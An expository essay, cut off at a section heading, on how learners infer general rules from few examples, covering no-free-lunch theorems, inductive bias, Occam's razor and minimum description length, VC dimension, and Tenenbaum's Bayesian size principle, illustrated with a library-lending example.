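# Learning general rules from small samples: simplicity, prior knowledge and spurious patterns

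## Why a few examples never settle the rule

Inductive learning means inferring a general rule from particular examples. A child does this when she calls an unfamiliar animal a dog after hearing the word used for a few others, and a computer program does it when it sorts new photographs after training on sorted ones. Past cases never logically guarantee the next one, so philosophers since David Hume, in the eighteenth century, have argued about what could justify the inference. Statisticians and computer scientists study it as generalisation, and ask when a human or machine learner will do well on new cases.

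A rule (or hypothesis) is a function that gives an answer for every possible case, including cases never seen. A rule is consistent if it gives the right answer on every example so far, and many rules can be consistent with the same few examples. For instance, doubling produces the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and makes the next term 32. A geometry problem produces the same five terms. If straight lines join every pair of n points on a circle, the largest number of regions they can divide the circle into is $1 + \binom{n}{2} + \binom{n}{4}$. This gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, but 31 for six. Both rules fit the first five terms, so those terms alone can't determine which rule is correct.

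### Counting the rules that still fit

The problem behind that sequence is general, and in a small enough case we can count every possible rule. Imagine a library that lends some books and keeps others in the building. A new assistant has to work out the rule by watching the desk. She notes whether each book dates from before 1900, whether it is large, whether it has a red label, and whether it stands on the ground floor. These four yes/no features give $2^4 = 16$ kinds of book. A rule marks each kind as either lent or kept, so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible rules. On her first morning she sees six books.

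| Book | Old | Large | Red label | Ground floor | Must stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 6 | no | no | no | yes | no |

Each example fixes the answer for one kind of book and so halves the number of consistent rules, leaving 32,768 after the first book, 16,384 after the second and 1,024 after the sixth. Those 1,024 rules cover every possible combination of answers for the ten kinds she has not seen. For any unseen kind, such as a small old book from upstairs with no label, 512 of the rules keep it in and 512 let it out. A seventh example would cut the total to 512 rules, but they would still split evenly on each of the other nine kinds. A single rule remains only after she has seen all sixteen kinds, when there are none left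 to predict.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the count for any finite problem. With n possible cases, k possible answers and m cases observed, exactly $k^{n-m}$ rules fit the observations. For any unobserved case, exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of those rules give each of the k answers.

### No free lunch

A learner here is any procedure that takes the six labelled books and returns a rule. How well does a given learner do on the ten unseen kinds, averaged over all 65,536 rules the library could be using?

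Those rules fall into $2^6 = 64$ groups according to the answers they give on the six books, with 1,024 rules in each. The learner sees the same examples whichever rule in a group is true, so it returns the same rule. On any unseen kind, that rule agrees with 512 members of the group and disagrees with the other 512. Its accuracy on unseen kinds therefore averages exactly one half within each group and overall, the same as tossing a coin.

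The learner's good and bad results also balance across the possible true rules. In each group, the learner gets all ten unseen kinds right for exactly one true rule, all ten wrong for exactly one, and five right for 252. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a version with forecasts. Someone predicts on three successive mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the mornings before. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method is right all three times in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in another three, and wrong all three times in the remaining one.

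Results of this kind are called "no free lunch" theorems. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) gives the best-known version for learning. It shows, roughly, that for any two learning methods, as many possible true rules favour the first as favour the second, if the score counts only cases outside the training examples. This holds even for cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back some examples and keeping whichever method predicts them best, and "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the method that predicts them worst. Averaged over all possible true rules, the two score equally well.

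Experience with earlier problems does not settle what sort of rule to expect, even if the assistant has worked in a dozen libraries where age decided the matter. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies when each whole library is treated as a single case and its complete rule as the answer. After any number of past libraries, the logically possible continuations still split evenly over all 65,536 rules for the next one. The argument also applies to evolution. In their toy model, each creature is born computing some fixed function, and a wrong answer on the day's test kills it. If the first generation is a uniform sample of all functions, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

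All of this depends on weighing every rule equally, which is a strong assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse the old criticism that averaging uniformly over rules amounts to assuming the next answer is still fifty-fifty, however many examples have come in. Nobody could learn in such a world, so all learners tie there. Wolpert knew the objection and answered that anyone who thinks the real distribution of problems is more favorable to learning has to show it, and that averaging over possible distributions brings back the tie. Sterkenburg and Grünwald put the burden of proof on him instead, since he gives no adequate reason for weighting either rules or distributions uniformly. They seem right about that, though their reply gives no positive reason to trust any particular learner.

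Real problems do not look like uniform draws from all possible problems. Labels drawn uniformly at random almost never compress. Of all bit strings of a given length, a fixed programming language can shorten at most a fraction $2^{1-k}$ by k bits or more, which for 20 bits is about one in 500,000. Yet Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, compressed the labels of standard image collections, and of most of the data tables they tried, far below the length that random labels would need. That rules out the uniform draw as a description of the problems people have collected so far. But concluding that the next problem will be equally orderly requires another inference from seen cases to unseen ones, which is the step in dispute.

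A weaker result does not require averaging. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that for every learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. In the library, whatever rule the assistant returns after six books, the true rule may differ from it on all ten unseen kinds. A colleague who had guessed the true rule from the start would then make no mistakes.

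### Inductive bias

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one rule over another when both fit the examples. A learner needs such a bias to predict anything, so the term is not a criticism. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) argues that even the general scientific preference for testing methods on held-out data must correspond to a bias towards some particular distribution of true rules.

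*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses a textbook distinction between two forms of bias. One form, a restriction, excludes some rules outright. Suppose the assistant considers only rules that look at one feature or none. Her model class, the set of all rules she can return, has ten members: "old books stay", "books that are not old stay", the same pair for each of the other three features, "everything stays" and "nothing stays". After six books, two of the ten still fit the examples: "old books stay" and "red-labelled books stay".

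A preference ranks some rules above others without excluding any. An assistant who prefers rules with as few features as possible puts the same two rules at the top but keeps the other 1,022 as candidates. Suppose a seventh book arrives, old, large, red-labelled and from the ground floor, and the desk lends it out. No rule in the restricted class fits all seven books, but the assistant with the preference moves down her ranking to a rule with three features, such as "old books stay unless they are large and on the ground floor".

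A prior is the weight a learner gives each rule before it sees any examples. It can express a preference by giving some rules more weight than others, or a restriction by giving some rules zero weight. If the assistant gives all 65,536 rules equal weight, its probability for every unseen kind stays at one half.

Restricting a learner to a small set of rules does not guarantee good predictions, as an example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows. The inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, and the data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit. A learner restricted to straight lines has 361 rules to choose from, returns f(x) = x, and predicts f(0) = 0. A learner restricted to functions of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$ also has 361 rules and finds one that fits perfectly, but predicts f(0) = 9. The second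 class looks contrived, and it was, but nothing in the three data points shows which class was contrived. Preferring straight lines is not a safe general rule either, because it fails badly on functions as simple as rounding down to the nearest ten.

### Training error and error on new cases

To measure how well a learner does, statisticians usually assume that all cases, past and future, are independent draws from one fixed but unknown distribution. In the library, this means that knowing which book is at the desk doesn't help predict the next one, and that the mix of books never changes. A rule's training error is the share of the examples it gets wrong, and its true risk is the probability that it gets a new case wrong. A learner needs the true risk to be low but can calculate only the training error. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the difference between the two the generalisation gap.

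The usual measure of error, unlike the one in Wolpert's theorem, includes new books of kinds the assistant already knows. If the six kinds in the table make up 90 per cent of new books, an assistant who memorises them and tosses a coin for the rest will be wrong about only 5 per cent of all new books, even though she does no better than chance on any unseen kind.

The reliability of training error as a guide depends on the model class's capacity, which is the number of different labellings of the same cases it can fit. Six books can be labelled in 64 ways. The class of all 65,536 rules can fit every one of them, so a perfect fit was certain in advance and is no evidence about other books. The ten rules with at most one feature can fit only 8 of the 64. Random labels would have a one in eight chance of being fitted perfectly by one of these rules, so a perfect fit is some evidence about other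 books.

### Ways of going wrong

Suppose the library's real rule is that old books stay. The rules below all fit the six books in the first table, but they differ in extension, the set of cases a rule applies to.

| Rule the assistant adopts | Kinds kept in, of 16 | Mistakes on the 10 unseen kinds | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old books stay | 8 | 0 | nothing |
| Books that are old or red-labelled stay | 12 | 4 | overgeneralising |
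| Only old books with a red label stay | 4 | 4 | undergeneralising |
| Only the three kinds she saw stay behind | 3 | 5 | undergeneralising |
| Red-labelled books stay | 8 | 8 | spurious pattern |

Overgeneralising means applying a learned rule to cases it was not meant to cover. For example, a librarian might refuse to lend a new paperback because it has a red label. Undergeneralising means failing to apply the rule to cases it was meant to cover, so she might lend an atlas from 1850 because it has no label.

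A spurious pattern, or shortcut, is a regularity that predicts the answers in the sample but fails on the cases that matter. Perhaps one donor put red labels on his collection, and all his books were old. As long as age and label go together at this desk, both rules have zero error on new cases, and testing on more books from the same desk cannot separate them. The mistake shows when the assistant moves to a branch that puts red labels on new novels, because the assumption of a fixed distribution no longer holds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a small neural network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. It easily sorted new pictures of the same kind, but a different set of test pictures showed that it was not using the intended rule, shape. Both rules fitted the training pictures. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary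 Game Theory Perspective* (2026), researchers have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, and a feature counts as one only by comparison with some other feature.

A rule overfits when it fits accidents of the sample, so that its error is much higher on new cases than on the examples. Suppose the clerk lent out the seventh book by mistake. The rule "old books stay unless they are large and on the ground floor" still has a training error of zero. Fitting the training examples perfectly, noise included, is called interpolation. But this rule is wrong about two of the sixteen kinds of book, while "old books stay" misses one of the seven examples and is right about every kind. If the seventh book was a genuine exception, the longer rule would be the better one, and we can't tell from the seven examples whether it was an exception or a mistake.

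A learner can also underfit if its model class contains no good rule. If the assistant considers only size and floor, every rule she can form gets exactly three of the original six books wrong. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that learning theory supports using small classes because they protect against overfitting, but that it does not identify which small class avoids underfitting.

So the learner has to add something that the examples do not contain, and there are three main proposals for what to add. The first is Occam's razor, which in its modern form is a preference for the shortest rule that fits. The second is to start from strong prior knowledge of the subject, and the third is to commit to as little as possible.

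## The case for the shortest rule that fits

Occam's razor, named after the fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham, is usually stated as advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations. Twentieth-century mathematicians turned this advice into methods for learning from data. In the early 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting with all computer programs at once and giving the shorter ones more weight. In 1978 Jorma Rissanen proposed choosing the model that allows the shortest description of the data. In *Occam's Razor* (1987), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved that a learner that can find fairly short rules that fit its data will predict well.

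The best argument for choosing the shortest rule that fits is that a short rule is less likely to fit by coincidence. There are so few short rules that a bad one among them is unlikely to fit a long run of examples by luck, while there are so many long rules that some bad ones almost certainly will. This argument does not assume that the world is simple.

### Why a short rule rarely fits by luck

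Suppose the library assistant is considering 1,000 rules, and each is wrong about 10 per cent of new books. Each rule has a chance of $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000, of getting 100 randomly drawn books right. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is at most 1,000 times that, which is under 3 per cent. With only ten books, each rule has a 35 per cent chance of fitting them all, so about 350 of the bad rules would fit, and she would learn almost nothing from finding one that did.

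The general version assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the learner chose a finite model class H before seeing any of them. Let m be the number of examples and d the probability of failure the learner will accept.

1. A rule with true risk above ε fits all m examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
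2. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. So the chance that any such rule in H fits is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
3. Setting this equal to d and solving for ε gives the bound:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/d)}{m}$$

With probability at least 1 − d, every consistent rule in the class has a true risk of at most ε. For 1,000 rules and d = 0.05, the numerator of ε is 6.91 + 3.00, or about 9.9, so the bound is 0.10 at 100 examples and 0.99 at ten. The bound at ten examples is useless, because a coin toss is wrong only half the time. Skipping the approximation in step 1 lowers it to 0.63, which is still worse than a coin toss.

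The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of rules, so a much larger class requires only moderately more examples. Reducing the bound to 10 per cent takes 100 examples with 1,000 rules and 169 with a million.

### Charging each rule for its length

The assistant doesn't have to stop at a fixed list of rules. She can instead choose a language for writing rules in bits, in which no complete rule is the beginning of another. A rule's description length L is the number of bits it takes in that language. In any such language the values of $2^{-L}$ for all the rules add up to at most 1. She can therefore divide her failure probability d among the rules and give each one the share $d \cdot 2^{-L}$. Repeating the three steps with these shares gives each consistent rule its own bound:

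$$\varepsilon = \frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/d)}{m}$$

One possible language for the library's rules uses five bits per condition: two to name one of the four features, one for yes or no, and two to say whether "and", "or", "unless" or the end of the rule comes next. "Old books stay" takes five bits. A more contrived rule says that old books stay, except that among large ground-floor books only the new ones stay. This rule needs six conditions, or 30 bits. Both rules fit the assistant's first six books, because none of those was both large and from the ground floor.

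If both rules still fit after 20 books, the bound is 0.32 for the 5-bit rule and 1.19 for the 30-bit rule. The 30-bit rule would have to fit 74 books to reach a bound of 0.32. However, "Red-labelled books stay" also takes 5 bits, so we can't use length to choose between the rule about age and the rule about labels. In other problems, a shortcut may be shorter than the intended rule.

For some kinds of logical formula, finding the shortest consistent rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method always finishes in reasonable time on large problems. Blumer and colleagues showed that a learner doesn't need the shortest rule. Given m examples of a true rule that takes ℓ bits, an "Occam algorithm" runs in reasonable time and returns a consistent rule of at most $\ell^c m^\alpha$ bits, where $c \ge 1$ and $0 \le \alpha < 1$.

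The limit on α excludes a learner that simply writes down all the answers, which takes about m bits. The length of an Occam algorithm's rule must grow more slowly than the number of examples, so on large samples the rule has to compress the answers. For example, if the true rule is 10 bits long, c = 1 and α = ½, the learner may use 100 bits for 100 examples and 1,000 bits for 10,000, and the error bound still falls from 0.72 to 0.07.

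Any class of rules with an Occam algorithm therefore meets the standard of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant set in 1984. The standard requires that, for any allowed error and failure probability above zero, some sample size is enough to stay within both limits, whatever the distribution of cases. The efficient version also requires that the sample size and running time stay manageable as those limits tighten. In 1990, Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved a partial converse for classes in which a rule plus a short list of exceptions is still a rule in the class. Any such class that is efficiently PAC learnable has an Occam algorithm. The length of the rule in their proof depended on the allowed failure probability, and Keinath-Esmail (2023) removed that dependence in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*.

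### Paying for mistakes as well

These bounds apply only to rules that fit every example, and real data contain errors. Rissanen's principle of minimum description length (MDL) allows for errors. In its two-part form, the learner adds the bits needed to write the rule to the bits needed to write the data once the rule is known, and picks the rule with the lowest total. For yes/no answers, the second part is a list of the rule's mistakes, so each mistake adds to the total.

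The seventh book was old, large, red-labelled and from the ground floor, and the clerk lent it out. The rule "Old books stay" takes 5 bits to state. Saying how many of the seven answers it gets wrong takes 3 more, and saying which one takes another 2.8, for a total of 10.8. "Old books stay unless they are large and on the ground floor" takes 15 bits, plus 3 to say that it makes no mistakes, for a total of 18. Under MDL, the short rule is better because its total is lower, and the seventh book counts as an accident.

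More evidence can reverse the decision. Suppose the assistant has seen 40 books, and the only old ones to go out were large and from the ground floor. With two such books, the short rule takes 20.0 bits and the longer rule, which includes the exception, takes 20.4, so the short rule is chosen. With three, the short rule takes 23.6 bits and the longer one still takes 20.4, so the longer rule is chosen. A Bayesian who gave each rule a prior of $2^{-L}$ and used the same code for mistakes would make the same choices.

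Solomonoff's method combines the predictions of all the programs that fit the data, rather than choosing one rule. It starts with every program that could run on a general-purpose computer and gives a program of L bits the weight $2^{-L}$. It then discards programs whose output contradicts the data and weights the predictions of the rest accordingly. Suppose only three programs remain, with lengths of 5, 7 and 10 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 32 to 8 to 1, so the shortest has 78 per cent of the total weight. If the next observation contradicts only that program, the 7-bit program's share rises to 89 per cent.

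If a program of K bits generates the data, this method gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less at most K times, however long the sequence runs. Each time this happens, the probability the method gives to the sequence observed so far at least halves, but that probability never falls below $2^{-K}$ because the data never rule out the program that generates them. However, no computer can carry out the method, because no procedure can work out in general what every program will eventually output.

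### Description length in neural networks

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) used MDL as a regulariser, a penalty added to a network's training objective to discourage overfitting. The usual penalties add up the sizes of the network's weights (L1) or their squares (L2). Neither measures how much information the weights hold, since a small number with many digits can store a great deal. The MDL penalty instead counted the bits needed to write down the whole network, with each weight written as a fraction. A weight of 0.1 takes few bits because it is 1/10, while 0.02234 is smaller but takes more because it is 1,117/50,000.

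The networks had to predict the next symbol in strings from six artificial languages. For each language, the researchers had a small "golden" network that gave exactly the right probabilities. They started from this network and used a genetic algorithm to alter its structure and weights under each penalty. The algorithm makes random changes and keeps the versions that score best. The table shows the percentage by which the final network's prediction error on test strings exceeded the theoretical optimum.

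| Language | Example | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal runs of a and b | aaabbb | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Equal runs of a, b and c | aaabbbccc | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Matched parentheses | (())() | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | [()]() | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | ((1+1)+1) | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Toy English | dogs think that dogs sleep | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

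Toy English shows the overfitting most clearly. Without a penalty, the network grew from 870 bits to 2,625. It predicted the training strings 4 per cent better than the true probabilities would, and the test strings 39 per cent worse. Under MDL, the network shrank to 414 bits and stayed close to the optimum on both. But it gave zero probability to at least one symbol that occurred in the test strings, which makes the error infinite. The 2.0 in the table comes from a correction for this.

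In a second experiment the algorithm could change only the weights, and the gaps narrowed. On equal runs of letters, every method finished within 0.2 per cent of the optimum. On matched parentheses, MDL finished 0.1 per cent above the optimum and the other methods finished 1.1 to 1.3 per cent above it.

These results are good evidence that the MDL objective leaves a correct rule in place where the usual penalties push the network away from it. They are weaker evidence that MDL finds correct rules, because every search started from a correct rule. The golden network for matched parentheses also came from an earlier search under MDL, which may have favoured MDL on that language. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, cannot minimise a count of bits, because the count jumps instead of changing smoothly. Abudy and colleagues ran gradient descent on three of the languages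 with L1, with L2 and with no penalty, and it drifted away from the golden networks each time.

### Preferring simplicity without assuming a simple world

In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2024) gives a "means-ends" argument for preferring simplicity even though the truth might be complicated: a learner can have some worthwhile guarantees only by keeping the model class simple.

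Simple here means low in capacity. The standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of cases that a class of rules can label in every possible way. The assistant's ten rules with at most one feature have a VC dimension of 3. They can label some sets of three kinds of book in all eight possible ways, but four kinds can be labelled in sixteen ways, which is more than ten rules can produce. The class of all 65,536 rules has a VC dimension of 16. Low capacity is not the same as a short formula. The sine curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have only one adjustable number, but their VC dimension is infinite, because for any sample size there is a set of cases that they can label in every possible way.

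The guarantee is uniform convergence. A class has it if, on a large enough sample, every rule's training error is probably close to its true risk, whatever the distribution. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a class has this property exactly when its VC dimension V is finite. The gap between the two errors is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{V + \ln(1/d)}{m}}$$

times a constant. When the gap is small, the rule with the lowest training error is probably close to the best in the class. A learner who wants this assurance must therefore use a class of limited capacity, and the lower the capacity, the stronger the assurance. Nothing in this argument requires the true rule to be simple.

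Preferring low capacity has an awkward consequence, since a class with only one rule has the lowest capacity and leaves nothing to learn. The guarantee is also only that the learner will find the best rule in the class, and that rule may be bad. Sterkenburg accepts both points and says that prior knowledge has to limit how far the learner simplifies. But often nobody knows enough to justify a small class.

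Sterkenburg (2026) extends the argument to those situations in a second paper, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*. The learner arranges a large class of rules as a sequence of smaller classes with increasing capacity, such as straight lines, then quadratic curves, then cubics. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's method of structural risk minimisation picks the rule with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for the capacity of its class. The method gives up some fit for simplicity, but it can still pick a complicated rule that fits much better.

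Sterkenburg's reason for this is that the learner can gain a lot and lose little. In his example there are 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. With d = 0.05, 10,000 examples and constant factors left out, the error term is 0.101 for a learner who treats them all as one big class. With the penalty, the term falls to 0.057 if the best rule is in the 25th class and rises to 0.104 if the best rule appears only in the 100th. The penalty improves the guarantee for 95 of the 100 classes.

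The philosopher John Norton has argued that simplicity only stands in for background facts, so preferring it works only when those facts hold. A 2022 paper by Falco Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues seems to support him. They derived sharper bounds for structural risk minimisation when the data came from the simpler of two classes, and for plain error minimisation when the data came from the more complex one. Sterkenburg replies that the learner doesn't know which situation she is in, but can get a clue from the result. A rule with low training error from an early class in the sequence is probably good. High training error, or a rule from a late class, suggests that the sequence suits the problem badly and that she should start again.

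This reply seems right for large samples but helps much less with a handful of examples. At 20 examples the error term for the 25th class is 1.28, which is too large to guarantee anything. Starting again also needs fresh data, because the guarantee holds only for a sequence the learner chose before seeing the sample. Sterkenburg says he has not ruled out other methods with equally good guarantees, and he leaves open how the argument applies to the very large networks that predict well with no explicit penalty.

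### Length depends on the language

Sterkenburg attaches simplicity to classes because the simplicity of a single rule depends on how one writes it. Suppose the library's catalogue has no word for "old" but has the word "nold". A book is nold if it is old, except that a large ground-floor book is nold if it is new. The perverse rule that took 30 bits before can now be written as "nold books stay", which takes 5. "Old books stay" now takes 30, because "old" has to be defined in terms of "nold", with an exception for large ground-floor books. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point in the 1950s with the invented colour word "grue".

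When the rules' lengths swap, so do their bounds at 20 books. Both sets of bounds are valid, and they don't conflict because the rules disagree only about large ground-floor books. If both rules fit 20 random books, such books are probably not very common at this desk, so neither rule can be wrong very often. The bounds give no reason to prefer either rule's answer for the next large ground-floor book.

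Defenders of description length have an answer that works only when there are many examples. The shortest descriptions in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other, and this constant becomes negligible with enough data. In the library example, the difference is 25 bits, which changes the bound by 0.87 at 20 books and by less than 0.01 at 2,000.

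Solomonoff's method has the same problem. Sven Neth argued in 2023 that its defenders face a dilemma, because they need the uncomputable ideal to escape dependence on language but a computable approximation to make actual predictions.

Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David first present the weighted bound as a justification of Occam's razor in their textbook, which Sterkenburg discusses. A page later they conclude that no rule generalises better than another just because it is shorter. The bound requires only that the learner choose the language for describing rules before seeing the sample.

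### Small classes of long rules

The first bound depends on the number of rules in the class, but not on their length or any other property of them. A thousand very long rules, chosen in advance, have the same bound of 0.10 at 100 examples as a thousand short ones. Judea Pearl had noticed this by 1978, nine years before Blumer and colleagues published. He wrote that simplicity was incidental to his analysis, since any equally small set of rules would have given the same results. Shalizi's *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) also rejects the common idea that such bounds explain or prove Occam's razor.

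In *Philosophy of Science* in 2020, Daniel Herrmann used this point to challenge the argument for simple rules. He described an "anti-Occam" learner that keeps as many rules as an Occam algorithm would, but keeps the most complex ones. By the same counting, it needs the same number of examples. Herrmann argued that neither learner is guaranteed to keep the true rule, and that both depend on the unstated assumption that the class contains enough rules similar to the true one for some rule to fit.

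Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that an Occam algorithm always has the true rule among its candidates, while Herrmann's anti-Occam learner may not. This is because the Occam algorithm is allowed to return rules at least as long as the true one. It therefore needs no assumption about similarity.

One obstacle is that there may be no most complex rule to start from, because any rule can be written in a longer way. Counting only the shortest version of each rule would fix this, but finding that version is NP-hard for some classes of rules. Another obstacle arises if the learner keeps every rule above a certain length to make sure the true rule is included. With n yes/no features there are $2^{2^n}$ rules, and nearly all are long. For ten features, the bound requires about 7,100 examples to get the error down to 10 per cent. An Occam learner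 choosing among 32 short rules needs 65 examples, provided the true rule is one of them.

Herrmann had also complained that description length depends on the language. Keinath-Esmail and Louis answer that learnability does too. For example, finding a consistent rule that joins a fixed number of "and" statements with "or" is NP-hard, but a learner allowed to join short "or" statements with "and" instead can find a consistent rule efficiently.

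Keinath-Esmail and Louis nevertheless agree with Herrmann's main conclusion that Occam algorithms give no reason to think a simpler rule is more likely to be true, and that any small enough set of rules will do if it contains the true one. Blumer and colleagues had written that the rules Occam's razor produces "with high probability will be predictive of future observations". Keinath-Esmail and Louis regard such passages as "decorative prose" around a technical result.

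They defend length as a practical way to order rules. Length has a natural minimum, so a learner who knows little can begin with the shortest rules and allow longer ones until something fits. They concede that any other ordering with a starting point could serve the same purpose. This learner has a real advantage over Herrmann's, but the advantage comes from having an order, not from using length in particular.

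With few examples, the choice of order matters a lot. If "old books stay" is the true rule, the weighted bound reaches 10 per cent after 65 books in the first language and after 238 in the language of the catalogue. The assistant has good reason to prefer the first language only if she already knows something about libraries, for example that they often restrict books by age and hardly ever by noldness.

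## The case for strong prior knowledge

The assistant preferred "old books stay" to "nold books stay" because of something she already knew about libraries. Many psychologists and computer scientists, among them Joshua Tenenbaum, Thomas Griffiths and Brenden Lake, think that most learning from a few examples works this way, with prior knowledge settling most of the answer and the examples settling the rest. Their main evidence is how few examples people need. A child can often pick up a new word after hearing it used for two or three objects, even though countless possible meanings fit those objects.

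DENDRAL, a program developed at Stanford in the 1960s and 1970s, worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) credits it with establishing that intelligence depends on extensive, carefully structured knowledge of a field as well as on general methods of inference. DENDRAL's builders wrote their knowledge of chemistry into the program by hand, whereas Tenenbaum and his colleagues express knowledge as a prior and use Bayes' rule to combine it with the examples.

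### Bayes' rule and the size principle

Bayes' rule gives the weight that each rule h should have once the learner has seen the examples X:

$$P(h \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(X \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here P(h) is the prior weight of the rule, and P(X | h) is its likelihood, the probability of getting exactly these examples if h is the true rule. Dividing by the sum makes the new weights, called the posterior, add up to 1. To find the probability that a new case falls under the true rule, the learner adds up the posterior weights of the rules that apply to it.

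In the library, the rule doesn't affect which books readers bring to the desk, so every rule consistent with the examples has the same likelihood. Bayes' theorem then eliminates the rules that an example contradicts and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. When the true rule does affect which examples the learner sees, the likelihood can also favor some consistent rules over others.

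Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), studied this with a game. A computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. The learner sees a few accepted numbers, picked at random, and has to work out which others the program accepts. If a rule accepts |h| numbers, each of them has a probability of 1/|h| of being the next example. The likelihood of n examples is therefore

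$$P(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

for a consistent rule and zero for any other. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. Among consistent rules, those with smaller extensions have higher likelihoods, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. Excluding 1, the range contains six powers of two and 50 even numbers. A random power of two is 16 with probability 1/6, and a random even number is 16 with probability 1/50. After one example, the likelihood favours "powers of two" by 50/6, or about 8.3 to 1. After four, the ratio is $(50/6)^4$, or about 4,800 to 1, because four random even numbers would hardly ever all be powers of two.

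A learner considers seven rules that include 16 and starts by giving them equal weight. The table shows the posterior weights in per cent.

| Rule | Members | After 16 | After 16, 8 | After 16, 8, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of four | 3 | 39.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Powers of two | 6 | 19.8 | 75.6 | 99.8 |
| Square numbers | 10 | 11.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Numbers ending in 6 | 10 | 11.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiples of eight | 12 | 9.9 | 18.9 | 0 |
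| Multiples of four | 25 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

After one example, no rule has more than half the probability, so the learner's predictions combine several rules. She gives the number 24 a probability of 17 per cent, because three of the seven rules include it. That probability rises to 24 per cent after the second example and falls to 0.2 per cent after the third.

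The size principle could not have produced this result without the prior. The smallest rule that fits 16, 8, 2 and 64 is the list of those four numbers, and its likelihood is about five times that of "powers of two". The learner settles on "powers of two" because she gave zero prior weight to nearly all of the $2^{96}$ sets of numbers from 1 to 100 that contain all four.

Eight people played Tenenbaum's game, rating how likely the program was to accept each of 30 test numbers. After seeing 16 alone, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 slightly higher than 9 and 17 higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two close to 1 and all other numbers close to 0. People who saw 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple arithmetical rule, rated nearby numbers highly, but their ratings fell below one half for numbers more than two or three beyond the examples.

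Tenenbaum's model reproduced all three patterns. It gave half of its prior weight to 33 arithmetical rules and the other half to the 5,050 possible ranges of consecutive numbers. Its predictions accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in people's average ratings. A version that always used the smallest consistent rule accounted for 47 per cent, because it generalised far too little from a single example.

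The experiment had only eight participants, and Tenenbaum chose the two kinds of rule partly from earlier data on which digits people find similar. It is still good evidence that people combine a prior of roughly this kind with the size principle, but it gives no reason to think that the prior accurately describes anything other than how people think.

### When the examples do not come from the rule

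The size principle holds only if the examples are drawn at random from the numbers that fit the rule. Suppose a friend picks four numbers she likes, and the program accepts all of them. She would have picked the same numbers under any rule, so every rule that accepts them has the same likelihood. The likelihood ratio between "powers of two" and "even numbers" would still be 1 after four hundred such examples. A learner who began with equal weight on those two rules would continue to give 24 a one-half probability of being accepted.

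Tenenbaum also tested a version of his model without the size term. It matched people's ratings after one example, but its predictions did not become more definite after four, and it accounted for 74 per cent of the variation overall. The people in his experiment had been told the examples were random, so their sharper judgements were reasonable.

Assuming that examples were drawn at random when they weren't can lead to large errors. If the rule is "even numbers" but the friend only thinks of powers of two, a learner who trusts the size principle will favour the wrong rule by 4,800 to 1 after four examples, and more strongly with each further example, reaching about 335,000 to 1 after six.

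### Flexible models spread their probability

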